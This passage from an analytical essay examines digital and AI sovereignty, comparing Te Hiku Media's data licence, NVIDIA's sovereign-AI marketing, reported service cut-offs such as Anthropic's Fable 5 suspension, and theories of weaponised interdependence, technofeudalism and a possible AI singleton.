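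Annotation is the hard part of this work. Many speakers move between Māori and English, so a speech recogniser has to detect which language is being spoken. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022), a project that consulted Te Hiku, therefore labels the language of every word. Dialects and old names are also difficult to transcribe. In its terms for using one set of recordings, RNZ, the public broadcaster, calls for a review of how well the transcription tools handle both. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this, since a tool can get nearly every word right and still get the name of someone's ancestor wrong.

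### The guardianship licence and OpenAI's Whisper

Te Hiku's recordings come with a guardianship licence, named after the Māori concept of *kaitiakitanga*. Under it, whoever holds the data looks after it for the community but doesn't own it. The Māori participants described in *Power to the People?* believe that any project using the data must directly benefit Māori, and that Māori must carry it out. The terms that RNZ published also forbid rebroadcasting or reusing the recordings except as agreed.

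A free software licence, which Kwet recommends, gives everyone the same rights. If Te Hiku had released its recordings under one, a company with thousands of chips could have used them as freely as a Māori school. The company would have gained much more, and might have sold the result back to the school. Such a licence protects people from a software owner's control, but it doesn't protect a small community whose data is valuable to far richer organisations.

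The guardianship licence also has drawbacks. Without the guardians' permission, it can keep out a linguist in Canada or a volunteer who wants to make a free app for children. Someone must also decide what counts as a benefit to Māori, and Māori who disagree may have nowhere else to get the recordings. Te Hiku is much more accountable than OpenAI because it answers to five iwi, but many other iwi also speak the language.

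The limits of the licence became clear in September 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than four times what the Māori speakers recorded in 2018.

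Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded on behalf of Papa Reo in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes their main questions on his blog. They asked where the Indigenous data had come from, who had given access to it, and who had given anyone the right to build something from it and release that openly. OpenAI let people download Whisper for free. For Te Hiku this made the problem harder to undo, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, though many programmers would count the free release in OpenAI’s favour.

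The objection applies even if Whisper is useful. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the post, reports that Te Hiku greatly reduced Whisper's errors by training it further on Māori and New Zealand English as an experiment, but would not use such a model in a product. This is awkward for the critics because it suggests that the disputed training gave Te Hiku something it could have used, but their willingness to give that up makes their position more credible.

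Te Hiku's staff also make a practical argument. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) maintains that leadership by the language community reduces bias, surveillance and inaccurate data. The point about accuracy is persuasive for a language with relatively few fluent speakers. Audio from the web may include learners' mistakes and wrong labels, and if schools or broadcasters rely on a model trained on it, the model's errors could spread into the language. But a careful outside company could hire fluent speakers to check its data, so this argument supports Māori participation more strongly than Māori ownership.

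A licence binds only people who get the recordings under it, so it can't stop a company from collecting Māori speech that others have put online. Te Hiku controls its own archive and tools, but not what others do with the language. Māori technologists were still raising the issue in late 2026. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) describes a workshop in which Amber Craig compared today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed land where other people already lived. Craig wants Māori to keep control of Māori data because its value otherwise leaves the community.

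Te Hiku bought its own machines to train its models, according to Tesserato's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), which summarises an article by the journalist Karen Hao. This means it doesn't have to send its recordings to a foreign cloud for training. An American company almost certainly designed the chips in the machines, since American companies design most advanced AI chips. But Te Hiku owns the chips, so they will keep working if their maker withdraws support. If Te Hiku rents a cloud to run a public transcription service, the cloud's owner could take the service offline, though the archive would survive if Te Hiku kept its own copy.

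### Sovereignty as a product

The chip company NVIDIA was one of the first to promote "sovereign AI" to governments. It defines the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. It has projects under that name in more than ten countries, including India and New Zealand. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines NVIDIA's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to 2025, along with material from cloud and model companies, and compares the companies' sales language with the way American and British oil companies once presented themselves in the Middle East.

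Part of the problem is that "sovereignty" has several meanings. Yew and colleagues use four from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. A "sovereign cloud" that keeps European records in Europe helps control what crosses the border. It does much less to exclude outside powers if an American company runs it, because that company may have to hand over data under American law and can close an account. Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to one of its cloud services in 2025. Many people would approve of that decision, but it shows that a company can cut off even a state's armed forces.

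The oil companies also put national names on foreign businesses. The Iraq Petroleum Company's main connection to Iraq was its location, and two European companies, Anglo-Persian and Shell, took 43.75% of the profits from the oil in its pipelines. In Iran, Anglo-Persian responded to disputes over control with complicated royalty formulas, which shifted the argument from politics to accounting. From the 1970s, new contracts gave producing countries more formal authority. Many still lacked the expertise to check what the companies were doing, partly because the companies had trained local workers to operate particular machines and kept research and engineering elsewhere.

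NVIDIA's training programmes raise a similar worry, and it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its toolkit for building models, NeMo, is free to download, but using it in a finished service requires a licence that starts at 4,500 dollars per chip per year. At that price, licences for a cluster of 1,024 chips, the size that Syed and colleagues modelled, cost about 4.6 million dollars a year. As with Microsoft's training of South African teachers, the skills may make people more dependent on the supplier than the software does. Still, much of what a developer learns by training a model with NeMo also applies to other tools. Yew and colleagues sensibly propose measuring how much of a programme's training applies only to the vendor's own products.

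They also apply the comparison to language. Model companies promise to preserve neglected languages, but they rely on workers who label and rank text, often for very low pay. The data company Scale AI paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. The resulting model may serve Telugu speakers well, but the people who supplied the knowledge have no say in it. Te Hiku's licence tries to prevent this kind of arrangement.

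Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Oil companies paid for something under the host country's land, while AI companies sell a country something it doesn't have. They reply that AI companies may still extract data when people use their products, and that the host country supplies land and electricity.

When Saudi Arabia nationalised the oil company Aramco, it kept the oil. But a government that nationalised an AI data centre would have chips that newer ones would soon outperform, and it would have to buy replacements from the same suppliers.

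The products still have some value, but a ministry that buys chips and runs an open-weight model on them is much safer than one that rents a sovereign cloud, for the same reason that Nayara's SAP software kept working longer than its email. A test would tell a buyer more than the word "sovereign" in a contract, so before signing, the buyer could disconnect the supplier for a week and see what still works.

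### Managing interdependence

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, accept that no country can do entirely without foreign suppliers and ask how a country should spend a limited budget. They work for the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. Like Brookings, they recommend "managed interdependence", but they also express it as a mathematical model.

The model divides AI sovereignty into four parts, namely data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and fit with local languages and values (N). Each part rises from 0 towards 1 as a government spends on it, with every extra dollar achieving less than the last. A country's sovereignty, S, is the weighted average of the four. The government also chooses its openness, O, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. It tries to maximise its welfare, W:

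W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the importance of sovereignty relative to openness. The numbers g and k describe how much the country gains from openness and how quickly the gains tail off, p is the exposure that openness brings, and λ is how much the government minds that exposure. The best level of openness is where a little more would add as much risk as benefit:

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

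With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.5, the answer is 0.75. If the government becomes twice as worried about exposure, so that λp = 1, the answer falls to 0.25. Two reasonable governments facing the same facts could therefore choose very different policies just because one is more worried than the other.

The model is more useful for deciding how to spend. Control over AI models depends partly on the product of data and computing, so unbalanced investment is wasteful. A country that reaches 0.8 on data and 0.2 on computing gets 0.16, while one that reaches 0.5 on both gets 0.25. Singh and Sengupta judge that India has footholds in data, computing and local norms but is weaker on models, and advise it to invest in data and computing together. They also warn that a domestic model can later become dependent on foreign services through updates and connections to other software.

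The weighted average understates the danger of lacking one essential layer. If all four parts count equally, a country with no computing could still score 0.75 by doing perfectly on the other three, even though it would have excellent data and an AI model it couldn't run. Real systems stop when any essential layer stops, so the weakest layer should count for much more. The model also treats exposure as a steady harm that grows with openness, but in the cases of Nayara and Fable 5, the harm was close to zero until the day someone suspended the service.

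UPI is perhaps the best existing example of managed interdependence. India kept control of the central switch that routes payments and let American companies offer competing apps on top of it, which probably helped UPI grow. The delays to the cap on each app's share of transactions show that India has found it harder to manage these companies than to let them in.

### Who paid, and who benefits

India has its own system for moving money, open to anyone with a bank account and a phone. A payment switch is mainly software, agreements and reliable servers, and a central bank can require banks to cooperate with it. A smaller country could copy much of this without advanced AI chips. But banks and app companies have absorbed the cost of providing free payments. Merchants may soon share that cost, and CNA's *India built world’s largest real-time payment system* (2026) reports that businesses fear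 even a modest fee would squeeze their profits.

Te Hiku secured recordings, a licence and its own speech tools for a much smaller group of people. This was possible because a speech recogniser for one language needs hundreds of hours of good recordings and a few machines, while a leading general-purpose model needs vast data centres. Much of the work was unpaid or poorly paid, as language revival usually is, and much of the money was public. The New Zealand government agreed to fund Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, so the grant ends in about 2027. If the government doesn't renew it, Te Hiku will keep its archive and models but will have to find another way to pay the people who maintain them.

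## What the cases share and where they differ

Local organisations own UPI's central switch and Te Hiku's speech tools, while foreign companies own the main systems in the other six cases. The table lists the answers to the five questions about dependence for all eight cases.

| Case | Who owns it | What stops without it | Cost of leaving | Who can cut it off or change its terms | Who gets the money and data |
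|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African schools | Mainly Microsoft | Digital lessons and office work | High, because teachers need retraining | Microsoft; provinces choose the supplier | Microsoft gets contracts and future customers; officials get pupils' records |
| Worldcoin in Kenya | Tools for Humanity | Nothing essential | Almost nothing, but irises can't be changed | The company; Kenyan regulators and courts | The company got iris scans and paid in tokens |
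| Free Basics | Facebook, with local phone operators | Free use of selected sites | The price of mobile data | Facebook, operators and telecoms regulators | Facebook gets users and browsing records; operators hope for paying customers |
| Nayara Energy | Microsoft | Email, messaging and stored files | Low for email, high for the archive | Microsoft; the EU and US through their laws | Microsoft gets fees and stores the files |
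| Starlink | SpaceX | Internet where cables and masts are missing or broken | New terminals, with few rivals to choose from | SpaceX; the US government; national regulators | SpaceX gets subscriptions |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Work that needs the newest models | Low for most Fable users, higher for Mythos users | Anthropic; the US Commerce Department | Anthropic gets fees and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days |
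| UPI | NPCI owns the switch; Walmart and Alphabet own the main apps | Most everyday non-cash payments | Minutes for an app; no close substitute for the switch | NPCI and its regulator | Apps earn little; apps, banks and NPCI handle the records |
| Te Hiku | Te Hiku Media | Its transcription tools and recordings | Other tools exist, but not other copies of the archive | Te Hiku | Te Hiku keeps the recordings; public grants pay for much of the work |

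How hard it is to leave varies almost as much within a case as between cases. It differs between Nayara's email and its archive, for example, and between UPI's apps and its switch. A claim that a country "depends on Microsoft" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which services and records are involved.

### Four kinds of control

Critics who say that a company controls a country's infrastructure may mean that it sets the terms, observes the users, takes revenue from them or can cut them off. Different parties often hold these powers.

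Every owner in the table, including NPCI and Te Hiku, sets terms. Facebook went furthest, by deciding which sites Free Basics included. Critics can reasonably object that the people who had to live with Facebook's terms had no say in them, but not that Facebook had the power to set terms, since all the owners have it.

The whole purpose of Worldcoin's scans was observation. In South Africa's schools, the main observers were education officials using a platform from an American foundation. With Fable 5, Anthropic began retaining customer data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get round its safeguards. It has also promised to show the US government its threat reports before publishing them. Both measures have a sensible purpose, but foreign users have no say in what the reports contain.

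These companies often don't collect revenue from their users as a foreign-owned railway would. Microsoft and SpaceX charge their users, but Worldcoin paid people to join, and PhonePe handles nearly half of UPI payments while earning little from them. Companies may accept little or no revenue now because they hope to profit later.

Whoever has the power to cut people off is not always the one earning money from them. The European Union, for example, had no income from Nayara's email to lose. In the earlier worked example, the country lost 75 from an unexpected cut-off and the owner lost 15. If a government orders the cut-off, the owner still loses 15, but the government may lose almost nothing. An owner's need for its customers therefore protects them less from the owner's government than from the owner itself.

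### Who gave the order, and what ended it

The owner reportedly ordered the cutoff at Kherson, the company's home government ordered it for Fable 5, and Microsoft and SAP acted because of European law in the Nayara disputes. Witnesses disagree on whether the Kherson outage lasted hours or days. Microsoft's suspension lasted eight days and Anthropic's lasted 18. SAP withheld support for almost 14 months before a court ordered it to resume.

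Four cut-offs are too few to show that one kind of order lasts longer than another. How long a cut-off lasts probably depends more on whether the supplier wants to restore the service and can do so safely. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and immediately worked to reverse it, whereas SAP's lawyers feared that its officials would go to jail.

The Fable 5 suspension ended through negotiations between the company and its home government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Foreign governments lobbied, but there is no sign that they took part in the talks.

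Anthropic's proposal for avoiding another such dispute has the same limitation. Under the proposal, AI companies would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A common scale could make government orders more predictable. Anthropic invited others to help draft it, but the partners it named (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are all American.

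Courts pressured suppliers but reached no final ruling on whether a suspension was lawful. Regulators succeeded in Kenya and India, where they only had to stop a service. Substitutes such as Rediff's email and Anthropic's older models reduced the harm during cut-offs but didn't end them.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can use private networks against people abroad. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, and a service often becomes more valuable as more people use it, so a few nodes become hubs. A user who leaves a hub on their own loses contact with everyone who stays, so even a better rival has to persuade many users to move together.

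A state with authority over a hub can gather information that passes through it. This is called the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also deny others access to the hub, which is called the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that enable it to use the hub this way.

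Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it as a cooperative in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by First National City Bank of New York. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records from the copy SWIFT kept in Virginia. In 2012, European rules adopted under American pressure forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Shared ownership didn't prevent governments from using SWIFT for their own purposes, which is a warning for anyone who wants an international consortium to own AI infrastructure.

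The theory predicts that states with jurisdiction and suitable institutions will observe other states and cut them off, while states without them will try to protect themselves. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch much of the internet's traffic but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off. The order to Anthropic suggests that export-control letters now partly fill this gap.

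The cases don't fit Farrell and Newman's theory perfectly. They describe states that use networks to coerce others, but Washington apparently demanded nothing from foreign governments in return for Fable 5. The reported order at Kherson came from a company's owner, and the theory, which is about states, gives owners only a small role. Lesotho hurried to license Starlink under the threat of a tariff. Farrell and Newman call that kind of leverage market power, because it comes from the size of the American market and not from control of a hub.

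They also expected the greatest danger to American power to come from its allies, who have the means to build alternatives. Some allies' responses to the June order fit this prediction. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, but he published the figure on the day Fable 5 returned, so it mostly reflects earlier decisions.

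Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks appeared in 2013, compares the June order with the surveillance they revealed. The order cut off access, which the surveillance did not, but he thinks the United States treated allies as adversaries in both cases. After the leaks, Angela Merkel called for a "European internet", and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

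Yet Europe still imports more than 80% of its digital technology, according to a 2025 study cited in *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (Kostis, Strich and colleagues, 2026). More than a decade of distrust evidently didn't lead to a large-scale departure. Farrell and Newman can explain this, since they expect states to stay in a network until its disadvantages outweigh its benefits. But almost any delay is compatible with that expectation, which makes the prediction about allies hard to test.

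*The Weaponized World Economy*, a later essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that other countries now use similar methods against the United States. If so, Washington has to expect retaliation when it uses a chokepoint, but only from countries that control something the United States needs.

### Monopoly or technofeudalism?

An ordinary monopolist tries to charge more and keep rivals out, and doesn't much care where its customers live. These motives explain why NPCI wants to cap each payment app's share, and why critics worried that Starlink would raise its prices once local competitors had closed. They are a poor explanation for the cut-offs, because Microsoft and Anthropic both turned away paying customers, and Anthropic had strong competitors at the time.

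Competition law can also make a chokepoint worse. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly and required it to open its network. According to Farrell and Newman, more institutions then joined, which made SWIFT harder to leave and exclusion from it more damaging. The remedy widened access to SWIFT but did not give users an alternative to it.

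The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis thinks "monopoly" understates what has happened. In his book *Technofeudalism*, he argues that digital platforms have replaced markets, and that the rent people pay for access to them has replaced profit as what drives the economy. In his account, ordinary companies have become vassals of the platforms' owners, and users are serfs. He told Moscrop (2024), in *Jacobin magazine's David Moscrop reviews my Technofeudalism*, that Henry Ford crushed his competitors in order to sell things, whereas platform owners don't need to sell anything of their own. They also don't need bailiffs because, as Varoufakis writes in Persuasion's *The Age of Cloud Capital*, a business can lose most of its customers if a platform removes one link.

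His theory predicts that platform owners will collect rent from everyone, rich or poor, and exclude those who disobey. UPI is a counterexample, because PhonePe and Google Pay dominate it without collecting much rent.

Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, argues that the big technology companies behave like capitalists. A feudal landlord could collect rent without improving anything, but Google's parent company raised its research spending from 16.6 billion dollars in 2017 to 27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent 42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. The French economist Cédric Durand, who has his own version of techno-feudal theory, holds that such investment mainly helps companies capture value that others produce. Morozov replies that Google makes a product, its search results, and that another company with enough money could also build an index of the web.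 The two were still debating in late 2025, in Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) and in Durand's reply in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025).

Morozov's more important objection is that the feudal picture leaves out the state. It suggests that weak governments have lost power to technology companies, whereas he stresses how much military spending and surveillance helped the American industry grow. The Fable 5 case strongly supports him, because one official's letter made Anthropic withdraw its newest product from its own users. The feudal picture would not lead us to expect a government to have that much power over a technology company.

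Starlink fits the comparison with feudalism better, at least in one sense of the word. Morozov points out that Marxists usually mean an economic system in which lords take what peasants produce, while most other historians mean a political one in which people live under arbitrary private power. SpaceX builds rockets and sells internet access, so it is plainly a capitalist company. But if Reuters' sources are right, soldiers near Kherson lost their communications because of one man's decision, and their government then tried to stay on good terms with him, which resembles feudalism in the political sense.

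### What the colonial comparison explains

If Kwet's version of the colonial account is right, poorer countries should generally lose most. The June order fits this poorly, because it covered citizens of France and Canada on the same terms as citizens of Kenya. It fits better with the view of Couldry and Mejias, who expect data colonialism in rich countries too.

Kwet could answer that rich countries can also be dependencies of an empire. Even Morozov describes weaker European and Latin American countries as "all but colonized" by American firms. But if France is a digital colony, it didn't become one because of a colonial past, so the comparison with ports and railways describes its position without explaining it.

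The colonial account better explains what happened before and after the suspension. An advocacy group's paper, *The Glasswing Trilogy* (2026), claims that all the named partners in the restricted programmes for the best cybersecurity models were American allies or Western companies, except one from India. If that is right, most poor countries had no access to Mythos for Lutnick to take away. Counting only cut-offs would make them look less affected than France, although they were worse off from the start.

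Afterwards, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and leaders of rich countries could argue their case in person. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president discussed options with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and planned separate meetings with Meta and OpenAI.

Rich countries also find it easier to pay for substitutes. In Sweden, AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, the bank SEB and the Wallenberg family's investment company founded Sferical AI to provide computing that doesn't depend on non-European clouds, though Kostis and colleagues point out that Sferical still runs on Nvidia's hardware. Few poor countries have five such investors. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

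India and Lesotho help separate the effects of colonial history from those of market size. Britain once ruled both, and both are much poorer per person than France. India refused Free Basics, built UPI and obtained at least an informal assurance from Washington. Lesotho, which is far smaller, was trying to save its clothing exports. The difference suggests that market size matters more than colonial history. But a large market doesn't guarantee success, since the European Union is richer than India and failed to get the assurance it wanted.

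This pattern is a problem for the other explanations too. Farrell and Newman explain well who can use a hub, but they say much less about which countries without one can bargain. Technofeudalism doesn't explain why some dependent countries get to negotiate with the infrastructure's owner. The monopoly account does best, because sellers everywhere give large customers better terms. Kenya is a partial exception. It doesn't have a huge market, but it was able to stop Worldcoin because it didn't yet need the service.

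Empire may well have helped decide which countries became rich, as defenders of the colonial account can still argue, but cases that begin in the 2010s can't test this. Market size may also matter less if substitutes become cheaper. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business uses and cost far less than American ones. If so, a small country could leave an American AI company more easily, provided it had somewhere to run the replacement.

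### What the cases can't show

The eight cases are a poor guide to how often dependence does harm, because each attracted attention when something went wrong or people resisted. When a ministry rents foreign software for ten years without trouble, nobody sues and few journalists report it. Free Basics is known mainly for India's ban, though many countries let it run.

Some harm leaves no public record, because export-control letters can stay secret and officials may stop asking for better terms once they no longer expect to get them. It isn't clear whether the well-known cases make dependence look more or less dangerous than it is.

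Farrell and Newman faced a similar difficulty and called their study a "plausibility probe". They chose finance and the internet because both matter to security and because the United States could use a chokepoint in only one of them, which let them ask what made the difference. The closest equivalent here is Nayara's pair of disputes with Microsoft and SAP. The customer, the sanctions and the court were the same, but the parent companies' nationalities, the contracts and the products all differed, and one pair of cases can't separate their effects.

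To estimate how often cut-offs happen, researchers would have to choose several hundred hospitals, ministries and companies before anything went wrong, follow them for years and record what each one lost. The losses matter because a 1% yearly chance of losing a service is far more serious for a hospital's only copy of its patient records than for an office newsletter.

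## Would one AI system leave plural societies in the same position?

The owners in all eight cases answered to at least one government and needed something from their users. If much of the world came to run on a single AI system, whoever controlled it might answer to nobody and need nothing from its users. Critics of digital colonialism have written little about this possibility because they focus on the power of several companies, or of the one or two countries where those companies are based.

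Kwet comes closest to describing a single owner, since he treats American companies and their government as one power, but the companies still compete with each other. Couldry and Mejias's data colonialism has two centres. The journalist Karen Hao told The Intercept (2026) that she set out to write about parallels between the AI industry and colonialism, then chose to tell the story through OpenAI because its decisions shaped what the public now thinks of as AI. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argues that calling poorer countries "data rich" makes it easier to extract their data and minerals. Michigan Public's *AI development is driving economic inequality, says tech critic Karen Hao* (2026) connects her critique with Pope Leo XIV's warning that AI could become a new form of colonialism. In these three sources, OpenAI is the main example of an industry.

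Other writers predict permanent rule by several rulers rather than one. Allison Stanger, as summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), compares AI companies to the British East India Company and fears "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a "limited set of actors" that includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu. Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026) uses the phrase "Global Compute Monopoly" in its subtitle but warns of ownership by foreign oligarchs and private equity funds.

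None of these writers appears to argue that dependence on today's companies will lead to dependence on one AI system. That argument requires combining their work with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, so these writers aren't responsible for its weaknesses.

### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a world with a single agency at the top. That agency would be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could also consist of values that every society had come to share, with nobody in particular in charge.

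A singleton is defined by its power, and infrastructure matters only as a means to that power. A world government could therefore be a singleton without owning any computing infrastructure, and a company that ran the world's only AI system wouldn't be one if a government could still seize its data centres.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Its main attraction is that it could solve problems that independent states can't, such as an arms race that every side wants to stop but none dares to leave. The main danger is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state goes bad today, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its citizens that life could be better. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to do this.

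Bostrom considered it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because people have organised in ever larger groups, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation-states and international bodies. The end of colonialism went against this trend. The British Empire, which once ruled about a quarter of the world's people, broke up into dozens of countries. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

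AI could provide a quicker route. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A company whose model scores slightly higher than its rivals' does not have such an advantage.

### A world where many worlds fit

The Zapatistas, a largely Indigenous rebel movement in southern Mexico, gave the best-known description of the opposite ideal. Their *Fourth Declaration of the Lacandon Jungle* (1996) says that the world of the powerful has room only for the powerful and their servants, and it describes the rebels' alternative: "In the world we want many worlds to fit." They wanted to build a nation with a place for all communities and languages.

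The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar calls such a world the pluriverse. In *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), he contrasts it with a single, market-driven global civilisation. He also rejects what he calls the One-World World, the idea that there is one underlying reality and that each culture has its own view of it. He calls this an "imperialistic notion" (quoted in Hanna Morris's review) because it lets the West present its own account of the world as the world itself.

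A government may respect a community's belief that a river is an ancestor and still classify the river as a water resource, and that classification determines whether someone can build a dam. *On design, development and the axes of pluriversal politics*, by Escobar, Tornel and Lunden, discusses what Escobar calls "ontological occupations", in which one people's way of understanding the world crowds out others' ability to make their own. Escobar adds that the process is never complete, even in Europe, where this way of thinking began.

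AI systems depend on classification too. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) gives the example of a street that becomes a list of visual features, which it calls "ontological flattening." Flattening can persist even when a system produces varied answers or collects feedback from many groups. An AI system might therefore be fluent in every language and still sort all societies' affairs into the same categories.

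Escobar's ideal is compatible with shared technology. The Zapatistas' statements reached supporters abroad partly over the internet, which many peoples use and nobody owns as a whole. Shared technology threatens the pluriverse mainly when its users can't change the categories built into it, or when one party can withdraw it.

### The argument and its first two premises

These ideas combine into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

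1. Whoever owns a layer that is costly to leave has power over the people who rely on it.
2. AI may come to underlie more of life than any present layer does.
3. One party may come to control that AI.
4. If so, plural societies would keep their own ways only at that party's discretion.

The eight cases support the first premise well, although the companies that depend on an infrastructure owner often have power over it too. For example, NPCI writes the rules for UPI but still hasn't enforced its cap on PhonePe.

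The second premise is a forecast, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for it in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI to compete with people in nearly all mental work, so that businesses, governments and cultural life come to rely on it at the same time. A payment switch only carries payments, whereas one AI model could help draft a country's laws, run its warehouses and teach its children. Competition would push everyone towards this reliance, because a firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over, which would make the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

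*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. That assumption is doubtful because a society in which most people had lost their incomes might be too poor or unstable to keep paying for new data centres. Progress may also reach people unevenly. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, so AI can't directly support much of daily life for the rest, though their banks and ministries may use it.

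Electricity shows why the second premise lends little support to the third. Almost everything in a modern city depends on it, yet nobody is close to owning the world's supply, because thousands of companies and public bodies generate it near where people use it. AI models are also fairly easy to swap at present, since most accept instructions in ordinary language. Switching is usually much easier than it would have been for Nayara to replace 18 years of customised accounting software. This may change as AI systems accumulate years of records about each customer.

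### How many parties control AI now?

The third premise is false today. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six months. If every closed model had vanished that week, anyone with enough suitable chips could still have run a model about as good as the best publicly available ones of early September.

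Benchmarks don't measure who has the chips, the customers or the money, and few organisations can afford to build leading models. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training one will cost a billion dollars by 2027. But they also report that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, though they're hardly evidence that one country is far ahead of the others.

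A small lead could become a large one if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the whole field has sped up this much, a three-month lag now represents as much progress as a six-month lag did then. So far the faster pace hasn't given Anthropic a lasting lead, since OpenAI caught up within days.

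A government could also gain control of several AI companies even if none of them became dominant. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and after the June 2026 suspension it's easy to imagine the Commerce Department stopping both companies' leading models by sending each a letter. The department couldn't recall Kimi's weights from people who had already downloaded them.

Values could also converge without anyone taking control. If most societies use models trained on much the same text, those societies might gradually come to want the same things, even with ten competing suppliers. This resembles Escobar's ontological occupation more than a cut-off does, and competition law would do little to prevent it. But nobody would then have the discretion that the conclusion describes.

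The conclusion depends on the second and third premises both coming true. As an illustration, if there were a 50% chance that AI will underlie most of life, and a 10% chance that a single party would control it if it does, the chance of both would be 5%. Nobody can reliably estimate the real odds, but even 5% would be high for something that might be permanent.

### A leader, a monopoly and a singleton

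"One AI system" can mean a leading provider with rivals, a monopoly that some state can still regulate, or a singleton with no power outside it. In the earlier example, a country lost 40 by leaving a cloud service that had a reasonable rival, while the owner lost 15. The same method shows how much worse the country's position could become.

| | Leading provider with rivals | Monopoly under a state's law | Singleton that needs nothing from the country |
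|---|---|---|---|
| Country's loss from leaving | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Owner's loss | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Owner's power advantage | 25 | 85 | 100 |
| Outside restraints | Rivals, courts and governments | One state's courts and government, and pressure from other states | None |

With no alternative, the country loses the service's full value of 100, though it saves the 10 it would have spent on switching. A monopolist still loses the country's fees, but a singleton might have no use for them.

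Most of the change comes from losing the rival, which raises the owner's power advantage from 25 to 85. If the owner stopped needing the country while a rival remained, the advantage would rise only to 40. This is a good reason to care more about preserving competitors than about the leading company's motives.

The owner's indifference matters more when countries try to act together, because a strike or boycott works only against someone who wants what is being withheld. If ten countries left at once, the original owner could lose 150, but an indifferent owner would lose nothing.

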